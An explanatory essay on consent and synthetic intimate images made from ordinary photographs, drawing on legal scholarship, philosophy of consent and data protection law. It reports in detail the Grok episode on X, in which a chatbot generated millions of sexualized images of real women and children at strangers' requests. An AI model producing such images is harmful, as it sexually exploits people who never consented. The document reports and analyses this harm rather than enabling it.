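# Consent and synthetic intimate images made from ordinary photographs

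## What synthetic intimate images are, and what consent does

A synthetic intimate image is a realistic image or video of an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act, showing a scene that no camera recorded. The maker usually starts with a source photo, an ordinary, non-sexual photograph such as a holiday snap or profile picture, and uses software to add the nudity or sexual act. The depicted person, whom the image appears to show, need not have undressed or met the maker, and may not know the image exists.

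Intimate recordings, unlike synthetic intimate images, are real photographs or films of a person nude or in a sexual act. The older account of intimate image abuse developed around these recordings. When a former partner posts a private film, or a landlord hides a camera in a bedroom, it is easy to say which permission was missing. Most people feel that permission is missing from a synthetic intimate image too, but it is much harder to say what that permission would be for.

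### Forms and names

People make synthetic intimate images in a few main ways. The oldest automated method places a person's face on existing footage of somebody else. Nudification alters a photo of a clothed person to make them appear undressed. In full generation, software that has learned someone's likeness produces an entirely new image. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024), an expert opinion on criminal law reform, adds manual photo editing, which typically involves no AI.

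Whose permission might be in question depends on how the image is made. A face-swap puts one person's face on a performer's body. Döring and Le (2026), in a guide to researching online discussions of the subject, count those performers as a second type of victim and note that their voices are largely absent from the debate. A nudified photo doesn't use a particular performer's body, because the software invents the part under the clothes.

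Newspapers and many scholars call this material "deepfake pornography", but many researchers want to drop the phrase. McGlynn and Toparlak object to both words. "Porn" generally refers to legitimate material that the people in it agreed to make, so the word plays down the harm and suggests consent that nobody gave. "Deepfake" began as the alias of a man who made such videos, and "fake" implies a clear line between real and unreal that does not match what victims describe. McGlynn and Toparlak prefer "sexual digital forgery", a term from draft legislation in the United States. Döring and Le still use the familiar phrase but consider "AI-generated nonconsensual intimate images" more precise because it emphasizes the lack of consent.

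That last choice has a drawback, since people can also make or commission such images of themselves. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) sorts sexual images by whether they are authentic and whether the subject consented, and gives examples of all four combinations. These include artistic nudity that someone makes of themselves with AI, which is synthetic and harmless, and a leaked private film, which is authentic and harmful. The term "synthetic intimate image" describes only the image, so consent has to be judged separately in each case.

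### History and scale

In 2017, the online magazine Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" had uploaded doctored sexual videos of famous women. Benn (2025) recounts the episode in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, a philosophical paper on why the people in such videos can object to them, and cites an often-repeated statistic. In a 2019 count by Deeptrace, a cybersecurity firm, pornography made up 96% of deepfakes, and 99% of that pornography put a woman's face on a performer. These figures are dated because they cover only what one company could find before today's image generators existed. They also don't show how many people the videos depicted.

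DeepNude, a 2019 app that has since disappeared, was an early commercial nudification tool. According to Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, its developers trained it only on images of female bodies, so it could realistically undress only women. Face-swapping was still the main technique until about 2022, according to Qiwei and colleagues. Diffusion models, which build a picture by refining random noise step by step, then took over, and makers needed less skill and fewer photographs.

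Use grew quickly after that. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites an analysis by the research firm Graphika that found 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 alone. According to the same paper, reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline, the American reporting line for child sexual exploitation, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. A report is a tip and may concern many images or none that depict a real child, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of the number of images.

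Surveys come closer to counting people. Döring and Le summarize two large surveys led by Rebecca Umbach. In the first, across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of synthetic intimate images. In the second, across three countries, 3.2% of adults admitted to creating, distributing or threatening to distribute such material, and 18.0% had viewed it. The victim figure is probably too low, because people can report only the images they know about, and many makers have no reason to tell them.

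### The Grok episode

The best-documented case of ordinary photographs being turned into sexual images on request began in the last days of 2025. It involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has a public account on the social media platform X. Users can address the account in a reply to anyone's post, and Grok's answer, including any pictures, appears in the same public thread.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how the capability arrived in stages. The public account could generate images from March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July xAI installed a model that better preserved the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. By 28 December the companies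 knew that users were producing sexual images of real people and had begun to investigate.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Users asked it to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.

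Estimates of how many of the 4.4 million images were sexual vary with who counted and how. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to identify images of women and the other to classify images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, and the group applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images to estimate that three million were sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 across the total.

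The Center's figure is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Many people consider it a violation to edit a photo of a woman to put her in a bikini, but the resulting image shows neither nudity nor a sexual act. The Center's criterion also did not require the person in the picture to be real. The number of synthetic intimate images in the strict sense among those public posts was therefore below three million, and nobody has published a figure for it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who watched the account for 24 hours and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. At that rate, the total over nine days would be roughly 1.4 million, the same order of magnitude as the other two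 counts.

Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from the last week of December. Of all the images, 6% showed a recognizable public figure. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53%, and four in five of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud also examined replies that called on Grok for any purpose, and 97.5% of them came from someone other than the author of the post.

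X limited image generation through the public account to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The practice continued on a smaller scale. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. It confirmed that in 1,526 of them, about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received one. Comparing this figure with the 65% from January would not show the effect of the restrictions, because the two studies used different definitions and have no common baseline. The later study is more informative about the targets, 80.9% of whom were feminine-presenting, and it found that 85.9% of the conversations concerned a single person. It puts private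 individuals at 22.7%, but the model that assigned people to public roles was right only 52% of the time.

Fontana and colleagues wanted to count non-consensual images, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so they relied on how each user had phrased the request. In 57 cases users wrote as if they were the person in the photo, and in the other 1,469 they referred to somebody else. The researchers treat this only as a proxy, since users can lie about being the subject, and someone asking for an image of another person may have had permission.

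Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and England and Wales brought into force an offence of creating such images. In early December 2026, the European Commission had still not finished its inquiry. Vergnolle (2026) noted at the time, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, that a European ban on nudification tools was taking effect that week.

### What consent does

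Conger and colleagues report that one woman wrote on X on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission," about a sexualized image of herself. Explaining what permission would have changed helps clarify her complaint.

Philosophers often explain consent in terms of claims. A claim is a right that another person do or not do something. People have a claim, for instance, that strangers not cut their hair. Someone who trims a sleeping train passenger's hair violates that claim, even if the haircut is good. A barber doesn't wrong a customer by cutting their hair, because the customer has waived the claim. Consent is the act of waiving a claim against someone, which permits them to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting. It removes the customer's ground for complaint but doesn't make the haircut a good idea. Consent is needed only where a person has a claim to begin with, so nobody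 needs a pedestrian's consent to notice her coat.

Any act of consent raises three questions: who gives it, which act it concerns, and what its scope is. Only the holder of a claim, or someone the holder has authorized, can waive it, so a woman's brother cannot agree to a haircut for her unless she has authorized him to. Benn argues that agreeing to have sex with someone is not agreeing to an image of it, which requires a separate act of consent. A hidden camera in a rented flat therefore wrongs a couple even if their sex was consensual. The scope of consent is the set of actions it permits. A customer who asks for a trim has not permitted a shaved head. Bouchaud describes teenage users who posted a photo and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Their requests did not permit the sexualized versions that other users then demanded under the same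 posts.

Consent can also be invalid. On the usual view, a waiver is valid only if the person is capable of making the decision, understands what they are agreeing to, and agrees freely. Children lack the capacity to consent to sexual images of themselves, so their agreement is never valid. An adult's agreement is invalid if they signed under threat or were deceived about what the picture was for.

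Canadian privacy law sets similar conditions, which the Privacy Commissioner applied to Grok in June 2026. Consent is valid only if the person can reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what an organization will do with their information. The Commissioner's guidelines generally require express consent when the information is sensitive, when its use falls outside the person's reasonable expectations, or when the use carries a meaningful risk of significant harm. Sexual images made from innocuous photos met all three criteria. The companies behind Grok replied that responsibility lay primarily with the users who typed the requests, and confirmed that they had no process for asking the people depicted. The Commissioner found that the companies had not obtained valid consent. This finding concerns companies' duties when they handle personal information, and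 does not settle what an individual who makes such an image owes the person in it.

For example, a woman lets a friend photograph her, fully clothed, at a wedding, and she posts the photo on a public account. A stranger uses it to make a synthetic intimate image of her. She agreed to the original photo and published it herself. She never undressed and nobody filmed her in private, so there was no undressing for her to permit and no private film to share. If nothing intimate was recorded, what was there to consent to?

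The most immediate objections to making sexual photographs of someone concern what happened to that person in front of the camera. When a stranger makes a synthetic sexual image from a woman's ordinary photograph, nothing sexual happened to her in front of a camera. Benn calls this the puzzle of deepfake pornography. She argues that the woman still has a claim, because making sexual images requires the consent of anyone whose likeness or photograph is used. Those who agree have to explain what that claim protects, since it can't be a recording. Critics must either describe what the stranger did to the woman in some other way or hold that he did nothing to her.

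## The permissions behind a real intimate image, and which of them a fake removes

A woman who objects that she never consented to an intimate recording may mean that she didn't agree to the sexual act, that she agreed to the act but not to being filmed, that she agreed to the filming but later asked her partner to delete the film, or that she let him keep it as long as nobody else saw it. Each of these is a separate claim, and waiving one leaves the others in place. Considering them separately shows how the case differs when a stranger starts from a holiday photo.

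### Four permissions

Benn argues that agreeing to sex isn't agreeing to an image of it, because whether an act is permissible doesn't settle whether making a picture of it is. Witnesses may give evidence in a British court, but photographing them there is illegal. Photographing a war crime is often permissible, though the crime itself never is. Guests may have sex in a rented room, but their host may not film them with a hidden camera. If someone films a rape, the victim has permitted neither the act nor the film, and the filming wrongs her again.

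Permission to keep a recording is easy to overlook because people seldom mention it until they want the recording back. In *A Breach of Trust*, a law article that draws on interviews with victims of online harassment, Waldman (2017) describes a woman he calls Kate M., who exchanged nude pictures with her boyfriend. They mostly used Snapchat, which deletes images and alerts the sender if the recipient takes a screenshot. Once she sent a picture by ordinary messaging instead, and immediately told him that it was just for them and that he should delete it, so he had her permission to look at it but not to keep it. After they separated, he posted several of her pictures on a meet-up site with her name and address.

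Showing a recording to other people requires another permission. Citron and Franks (2014), in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, compare giving someone an intimate image to handing a waiter a credit card, which doesn't permit him to go shopping with it. "Consent is contextual; it is not an on/off switch," they write. After hundreds of websites published nude images of a woman named Holly Jacobs, police officers told her that her former boyfriend owned the photos and could share them freely because she had given them to him voluntarily. Citron and Franks were arguing against this view, which treats permission to have the photos as permission to share them.

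A single relationship can involve all of these permissions. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a law review article, begins with a woman who emailed nude photos to her boyfriend and had sex with him over video calls. She told him to delete the photos, but he kept them, and he secretly recorded the calls. After she left him, he threatened for years to send everything to her family, friends and coworkers. She had agreed to the calls but not to being recorded, and she had withdrawn any permission to keep the photos. She had never agreed to let anyone else see the photos or the recordings.

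The table applies the same four questions to four cases. Each entry describes what the depicted person permitted.

| Case | The sexual act | Recording it | Keeping the recording | Showing it to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple film themselves and show the film only to people they both chose | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, for those viewers |
| A former partner passes on a film the couple made for themselves | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, perhaps only while the relationship lasted | Not permitted |
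| A host secretly films a couple in a rented room | Permitted, between the two of them | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| A stranger makes a synthetic intimate image from a holiday photo | No act took place | Nobody recorded one | No recording exists | No recording exists |

The entries in the last row mean that there was nothing to permit, not that permission was missing. The host filmed something that was really happening without the permission he needed, whereas the stranger with the holiday photo filmed nothing. The woman had set no terms for an intimate recording that he could break, and she had given no earlier permission that she could withdraw. He does now have an image, and if he shows it to people, that may wrong her too. But if he needed her permission, it was for making and showing this new picture, which none of the four permissions in the table covers. Kirkpatrick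 (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, a philosophical paper on authority over one's own image, describes such a maker as using the woman's identity as raw material for an image that shows her doing things she never did, in a form she never agreed to.

Some synthetic images are made from a real intimate recording. A face-swap starts from a film of a performer, who may have agreed to the sex, the filming and the release. George (2024) points out in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* that she probably never agreed to have another woman's face on her body, so the maker goes beyond what she did agree to. The last row of the table still applies to the woman whose face he adds.

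One person can also suffer both kinds of wrong. In *Automating Harm*, a policy paper on American state law, McRho (2026) describes the case of Breeze Liu, who learned in 2020 that a pornography site was hosting videos of her. Someone had used a nude video of her, recorded without her consent, to fabricate scenes of her performing sex acts. Liu could object to the covert recording on ordinary grounds. She could also object to the fabricated scenes, even if the original video had been innocent.

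### The breach-of-trust model

The first laws on intimate images concentrated on former partners. Citron and Franks describe "Jane", who let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he assured her that only he would see the picture. After they broke up, he posted it with her contact details, and strangers began writing to her for sex. The police told her that he had broken no law. He might have been prosecuted if he had taken the photo secretly. But he wronged her by breaking the promise on which she had agreed to it, and in her state it was legal to publish a naked photo that the person had agreed to pose for.

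Citron and Franks counted only six states with such an offence in 2014, and Waldman counted 35 by the end of 2016. New Jersey's law, in force since 2004, was the earliest and broadest. It criminalised disclosing an image of a person "whose intimate parts are exposed" or who is engaged in sexual contact, unless that person had consented to the disclosure.

California's 2013 law followed Jane's story much more closely. It applied only if the person distributing the picture had also taken it, so it left out pictures that victims took of themselves. The two people had to have agreed or understood that the image would stay private. The distributor had to intend serious emotional distress, and the depicted person had to suffer it. In England and Wales, the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* likewise made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a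 person shown in it, intending to cause that person distress. Showing that distress was a natural consequence of the disclosure was not enough to prove that intention.

Waldman gives the fullest reasoning for this approach, although he is writing about civil claims. He argues that victims should sue for breach of confidentiality. A person commits this civil wrong if he receives information in circumstances that he knows or should know are confidential, then causes harm by passing it on without consent. His motive doesn't matter, and he need not have been close to the victim. Waldman gives the example of a man he calls Steven, who sent naked photos to someone he had only chatted with on the dating app Grindr. The other man had sent his own photos first, and the next day Steven's were online. In Waldman's view, the customs of the app and the mutual exchange were enough to make the photos confidential,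 so posting them was a breach.

The model therefore has two fixed elements, an original image and an expectation of privacy, and many statutes added a third, intent to harm. All three cause problems when the image is synthetic.

The original image is the most obvious difficulty. George explains that phrases such as "person whose intimate parts" exclude synthetic images, because the exposed body isn't the depicted person's. English law at the time of the 2015 Act went further and expressly excluded pictures that were private or sexual only because someone had altered them. (Parliament has since replaced that offence with others, which, as the College of Policing notes in its guidance, extend to images that only appear to show someone in an intimate state.)

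Jane had an expectation of privacy in a particular photo that she had entrusted to a particular man. A woman who posts a holiday photo on a public account has no such expectation about that photo, and a stranger who copies it has not received it in confidence. The law that Waldman relies on protects only information that is neither trivial nor in the public domain. The woman's naked body is private, but the stranger has never seen it, so he has no private information about it to disclose.

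Sometimes the maker betrays a confidence. If a woman sends a friend an ordinary photo that she has never posted, and he uses it to make a fake nude of her, he has abused her trust. That may hurt her more than anything else he did. But she could make the same complaint if he had used the photo in an advertisement, so the betrayal doesn't explain what is wrong with the sexual image in particular.

The requirement of intent also suits synthetic images poorly. A maker may want sexual pleasure, money or the approval of other men online, and may hope that the depicted person never finds out. The requirement already left out many former partners who shared real intimate images. In the studies that McRho reviews, very few people who had shared such images gave revenge or hatred as a reason, and they more often mentioned amusement, gossip or social rewards. Removing the requirement would help people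 in Jane's position, but a statute that covers only real bodies would still not reach the stranger with the holiday photo. McRho compared the laws of all 50 states and concluded that most still concentrate on intent and distribution. This is one reader's classification, and the statutes change quickly, but it suggests that lawmakers have long treated the former partner as the standard case.

### Who can become a target

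A former partner can share only the intimate images he has, so he puts at risk only people who once let him have one or whom he filmed in secret. The maker of a synthetic intimate image needs no relationship with the person depicted. According to George, 99% of the people in deepfake pornography in 2019 were actresses or musicians. A convincing fake then required hundreds of pictures of a face, which mostly limited makers to people whom photographers followed. By 2023, a maker could produce a one-minute video from a single picture in under 25 minutes.

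People who make fake intimate images still often choose someone they know, such as a classmate, colleague or former girlfriend. George cites a finding that 63% of the users of one chatbot for making such images uploaded photos of women or girls they knew personally. But makers no longer need to have been intimate with the person, or even to have spoken to her.

Refusing to pose naked also gives no protection against a fake. Someone who never lets a partner photograph her naked can't become the victim of a leak like Jane's, and people have used this to blame those who do. Citron and Franks quote the operator of a "revenge porn" site, who said that women who let someone take nude photographs of them had reduced their own expectation of privacy. That argument is bad because trusting one man with a picture isn't trusting everyone. It doesn't apply at all to the woman with the holiday photo, because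 nobody asked her for anything she could have refused.

Telling all women not to post photos of themselves, which George mentions as one of the "nuclear options" people have proposed, asks a great deal of them and would not work very well, since friends, schools, employers and newspapers post photographs too. For some people it would mean giving up their work. In 2018 the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub received a pornographic video with her own face in it, which someone had made from publicly available photos. She had recently appeared on BBC News and Al Jazeera to condemn the ruling party's support for men accused of raping and murdering a child, which she could hardly have done without showing her face. People shared the video tens of thousands of times, and Ayyub later wrote that she had begun to censor herself.

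### The case for continuity

Several legal scholars think synthetic images look like a new kind of thing in this comparison because it starts with the wrong example. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-based sexual abuse*, coined that term for the non-consensual creation or distribution of private sexual images. Their definition mentions no relationship, promise or motive, and because it covers creation, it can apply before anyone shares an image. McGlynn's summary of her research, *Image-Based Abuse*, now lists deepfakes as an example, alongside "revenge porn" and covert photographs taken up women's skirts.

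In *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’* (2017), McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton describe these practices as a continuum. They take the idea from Liz Kelly, who used it in 1988 to connect forms of sexual violence that the law treated separately. Kelly used the word to mean both a series of events that shade into one another without clear boundaries and a group of events with a basic character in common. The article appeared months before the first deepfakes made the news, and it already included "sexualised photoshopping".

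The differences of degree are easiest to see in the covert photographs. When a man photographs a woman under her skirt in a supermarket, she is in a public place, has no relationship with him, and has made no agreement with him about a picture. Almost everything in Jane's story is missing, yet few people would say that he does her no wrong. The only element left is that the camera captured her real body, and a synthetic intimate image removes that too. Such images are older than the software. McRho mentions a nineteenth-century New York photographer, Le Grange Brown, who was accused of pasting the heads of young society women onto other women's nude bodies and selling the pictures in saloons.

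McGlynn and colleagues give five features of the common character. The imagery is sexual. Most victims are women and most perpetrators are men. The harassment that comes with the images is itself sexualised. The harms are breaches of rights to dignity, sexual autonomy and sexual expression. The public, the law and policymakers tend to play the abuse down. As an example of this last feature, they cite a British government minister who told one of them that altered images, though distressing, could not do as much harm as images of "real private, sexual events". They reply that victims' experiences suggest otherwise, and that whether an image was sexual from the start matters little to many victims.

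This is a good reason for legislators to deal with the practices together, but it does less to explain what the stranger did to the woman in the holiday photo. Four of the five features describe the picture, the usual pattern of abuse or society's reaction to it. Some would be absent if a woman made a synthetic image of a man and harassed nobody, yet he might still have a complaint. Only the breach of rights describes something a maker does to a particular person, and it isn't obvious how he interferes with her sexual autonomy when she has taken part in no sexual act.

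McGlynn and colleagues suggest an answer in a footnote. They write that the edited version of a photo counts as private even if the original was public, because the depicted person has lost the freedom to choose how to portray her sexual self. This is an unusual use of "private". Jane's photo was private because only one man was supposed to see it, whereas the edited holiday photo is private because only the woman should decide whether such a picture of her exists. If people do have a claim to decide that, the four permissions behind an intimate recording seem to be particular ways of exercising the claim, and the stranger can violate it without violating any of the four. The claim would need limits, though, since it might otherwise forbid a sexual drawing of a real person, or a written story about one.

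## What posting a photo in public permits others to do

Someone who has a right to decide whether a sexual picture of her exists can also waive that right. People sometimes argue that she does so by posting an ordinary photo on a public account, because she knows that strangers can copy and alter it.

Accepting a risk is different from giving permission. A cyclist who leaves her bike unlocked outside a shop knows that somebody may take it. She may be careless, but she hasn't given the bike away. Likewise, when a woman posts a holiday photo knowing that nudification software exists, her knowledge of the risk doesn't give anyone permission to use the software on her photo. Posting the photo waives her claim against sexual images made from it only if posting is itself an act of consent and that consent covers such images.

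A rule that treats posting a photo as permission to make intimate images from it would also harm people who post photos. Ding and Suresh (2025) note in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that image-based abuse already leads victims to retreat from online spaces. Under such a rule, people could keep their right to object to these images only by retreating. That is a reason not to adopt the rule, but it doesn't settle what people who post photos have agreed to.

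### How far an act of consent reaches

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks what determines which actions a person's consent covers. In a review of the book, Woodard gives the example of a woman who tells a friend that he can stay in her summer house while she is away, and asks whether he may also bring his partner or his dog.

One answer is that others may do whatever the person who posted the photo intended to permit. An action falls within the scope of her consent if she means to release them from their duty not to do it. This view is attractive because consent lets people control their own boundaries, and they have most control if their own intentions determine what they have consented to. Alexander, Hurd and Westen go further in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, arguing that consent is simply an attitude, which a person need not communicate.

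But intentions can rest on mistakes. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" because she thinks her friend has a golden retriever, when he has a Labrador. She never intended to permit a Labrador, and may privately dislike them. Intuitively, he may still bring the dog, because what she told him matters more than what she had in mind.

A second answer is that she permits only what she successfully communicates. She must intend to permit the action, and he must understand this from what she says or does. This account still requires the intention, so it has the same problem with the Labrador.

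Dougherty's third account therefore relies on evidence. A person consents by doing something that expresses her will, such as making a request, and the scope of her consent depends on which interpretation of her act the evidence supports. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) quotes the full principle. The person must have consented and not withdrawn her consent. The available evidence must sufficiently support the interpretation that she means her consent to cover the action, and the evidence the other person would have if he made the inquiries he ought to make must also support it sufficiently. Conventions and what he knows about her both count as evidence. He needs better evidence when a misunderstanding would have worse consequences, and sometimes he has to ask her.

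### A graduation photo on an open account

A graduate posts a photo of herself in a cap and gown on a public account. She hopes old classmates will congratulate her, and she doesn't think about strangers. A stranger looks at the photo, saves it, reposts it with a comment of his own, mocks her cap, and finally uses software to make a fake nude image of her.

A student who posts a photo with only her classmates in mind may not intend to let a stranger look at it. But an open account is good evidence that strangers are allowed to look, even if she left it open by mistake. In any case, a stranger probably needs no permission to look at a published picture.

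It is less certain that she permits him to save or quote the photo. If the platform has buttons for both and she knows how people use them, that suggests she permits their ordinary use. It wouldn't follow that he may collect hundreds of her photos, or send this one to a group that harasses women. On the intention account, she might not have permitted even one ordinary repost if it never occurred to her that a stranger would want to make one.

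She doesn't mean to permit mockery, and nothing about the post suggests that she does. But the stranger's joke, though it may be unkind, probably doesn't violate any claim of hers, because people don't generally need permission to make fun of a hat. The scope of her consent matters only for actions she has a claim against, so having to put up with mockery doesn't show that she must put up with someone making a synthetic nude image of her.

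On any of these accounts, her post doesn't permit the stranger to digitally undress her. She didn't intend to permit it and didn't communicate that she did, and a graduation photo isn't evidence that she did. The stranger could also have messaged her to ask.

A common practice is evidence of consent only if it shows what people who post photos mean to permit. Even if undressing other people's photos has become common, that doesn't show that the people who posted them meant to permit it, just as a rise in burglary wouldn't show that householders had started inviting burglars in. The evidence would be different if the person in the photo had posted it herself in a forum where people ask for such edits, as the Grok users who wrote as if they were the person in the photo may have been doing.

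The accounts disagree about a graduate who is secretly willing to let strangers make such images. If consent is only an attitude, she may have consented without telling anyone. Dougherty disagrees, and gives the example of a car owner who would gladly let others use the car but has never expressed this. A joyrider who takes it still acts without the owner's consent.

Ichikawa agrees about the car but objects that Dougherty's principle confuses a lack of care with a lack of consent. He imagines that a neighbor asks to have friends over in Ichikawa's yard, and that a passing train drowns out his reply, "sure, that's fine". Ichikawa thinks he has consented, and that a neighbor who goes ahead without checking wrongs him by being careless about his rights. Under Dougherty's principle, the consent doesn't cover the visit at all, because the neighbor's evidence is poor. Woodard makes the more practical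 objection that the principle requires so much weighing of evidence and stakes that people will struggle to settle real disputes with it. Neither objection helps the stranger much, since he never asked the graduate and so has no unclear answer to interpret.

### The norms of the setting

Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information carries the norms of the setting in which people share it, and that moving it elsewhere can breach those norms even if everyone could already see it. On this theory, a stranger who uses someone's photo may have intruded on their privacy even though the photo was public. Nissenbaum developed the theory in response to what she had called "the problem of privacy in public" in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998).

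Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness concern what people reveal in a given setting, so a patient tells her doctor about her health but not her salary. Norms of distribution concern where the information may go next. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor. Many patients wouldn't mind that, but they would be unhappy if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

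The graduate shared her photo in a setting where people announce good news and others congratulate them. An aunt who forwards it to a cousin respects the norms of that setting. A stranger who alters it and posts the result on a pornographic forum violates them, even though the forum's members could have found the original themselves.

These norms apply whether or not the person posting the photo thought about them. For Dougherty, they would be evidence of what that person permits. Nissenbaum gives them a larger role because she doesn't think individual agreements are enough online. In a 2011 essay, she argues for substantive norms, specific to each context, that limit what websites may collect and with whom they may share it.

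However, contextual integrity applies better to the source photo than to the finished image, because it is a theory about flows of information and an invented body isn't information about the graduate. If the stranger keeps the image on his own computer, he has taken only a photo that he was free to look at and perhaps to save. The theory also depends on agreement about what the norms are. On a platform where users make nude images from each other's photos every day, someone has to decide whether the norm is what those users do or what the people in the photos can reasonably expect.

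### Clicking "accept"

Most people who post photos have also accepted a platform's terms of service, which can be very broad. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, reports that the terms of Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace website, allowed the company to use, distribute, reproduce and modify whatever people published there. Benn considers the objection that people who accept such terms have given up control of their images, even when someone wants to make pornography from them.

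Her first reply is that clicking "accept" is very poor consent. People don't know enough about what they are agreeing to, and they can't easily refuse when a service has become essential. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of Nissenbaum's theory, quotes her observation that "people do not read privacy policies, do not understand them when they do". According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical paper, valid consent requires a person to understand that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is asked to consent to. Someone who accepted a platform's terms in 2015 could hardly have understood them as a request to let strangers turn her photos into nude images with software that didn't exist yet.

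If a click is never consent, the platform also lacks permission to store the graduate's photo and show it to her friends, so this reply needs qualifying. The click seems to be good enough evidence of consent to uses she obviously wants, but far too weak as evidence of consent to a sexual image.

Benn's second reply is that sexual consent works differently from other consent. A patient's nominated proxy can agree to medical treatment while she is unconscious, but can't agree to sex or pornography on her behalf. Benn adds that people arguably can't give open-ended consent to sex or sexual images either. Israel (2024), in *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent*, suggests a possible reason. He argues that consent is valid only if the person giving it can justifiably trust the other to stay within its scope, and nobody could have that trust in every future user of a platform.

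But Benn doesn't explain why sexual consent has these special features, and someone defending the stranger may deny that editing a clothed photo belongs in the same category as sex. The breadth of the consent can't be the whole problem either, because a performer might sensibly permit a studio to make many synthetic images of her, and the English offence of creating such images allows for a "general consent" that covers the particular act.

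The objection also does not apply to people who copy photos from a site. Russmedia's terms gave rights to Russmedia, so a user who accepted them gave no rights to a man who copied her photo. Benn's replies matter most when the company that holds the photo also supplies the tool used to alter it, as happened with Grok.

### Photos that somebody else posted

Suppose the graduate posts a photo that also shows a classmate, who doesn't know it is going online. A stranger uses the photo to make fake nude images of them both. If posting it waived the graduate's claim against such images, the stranger would wrong only the classmate, though he did the same thing to both and probably doesn't know which of them posted it.

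Many photos online were posted by someone other than the person in them. Friends post pictures of parties, schools post pictures of sports days, and newspapers publish pictures of people in the street. The people in these pictures may have agreed to a particular use, or may not have known they were being photographed. If parents let a school put their daughter's photo on its website, the school can't give others permission to use it more widely. The parents couldn't permit a sexual image either, since, as Benn points out, they may consent to invasive medical procedures for their child but not to pornography of the child.

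Relatives disagree even about ordinary posts. In 2020 a Dutch judge ordered a woman to delete pictures of her three grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after her daughter had asked her several times to take them down (PetaPixel, *Dutch Court Orders Woman to Delete Photos of Her Grandchildren*, 2020).

On Dougherty's principle, consent no longer covers an action once the person who gave it has revoked it, and Ichikawa agrees that she can revoke it without the other person noticing. If the graduate deletes her photo and says that she wants nobody to use it any more, she may withdraw her permission even from people who never see the message. Deleting it silently is less clear, since people also delete photos because they are tired of them. She can't make people erase the copies they already have, but that doesn't mean she permits them to keep using those copies, just as the owner of a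 stolen bike still owns it even if she never gets it back.

### European data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, the fact that a photo is already public does not give others general permission to reuse it. A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, and anyone who uses it within the scope of the regulation needs a lawful basis, such as consent. IDPC's *Social Media*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, applies this requirement to someone who uploads a picture of another person to an open profile. According to Privacy Company's *Deepfakes and the GDPR*, anyone covered by the regulation who is making a deepfake must also tell the person depicted.

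The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about a person's sex life. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such data in a case against Russmedia. According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person placed an advertisement on the company's site in 2018, falsely stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her phone number and photographs, which came from her own social media accounts, according to Euronews (2025). Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

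Woods notes that nothing suggests the photographs were intimate. The sexual element was the claim the advertiser attached to them, and the Court held that such a claim is sensitive data even if false. The regulation has an exception for sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public herself. This woman had made her appearance public, but she had published nothing about her sex life.

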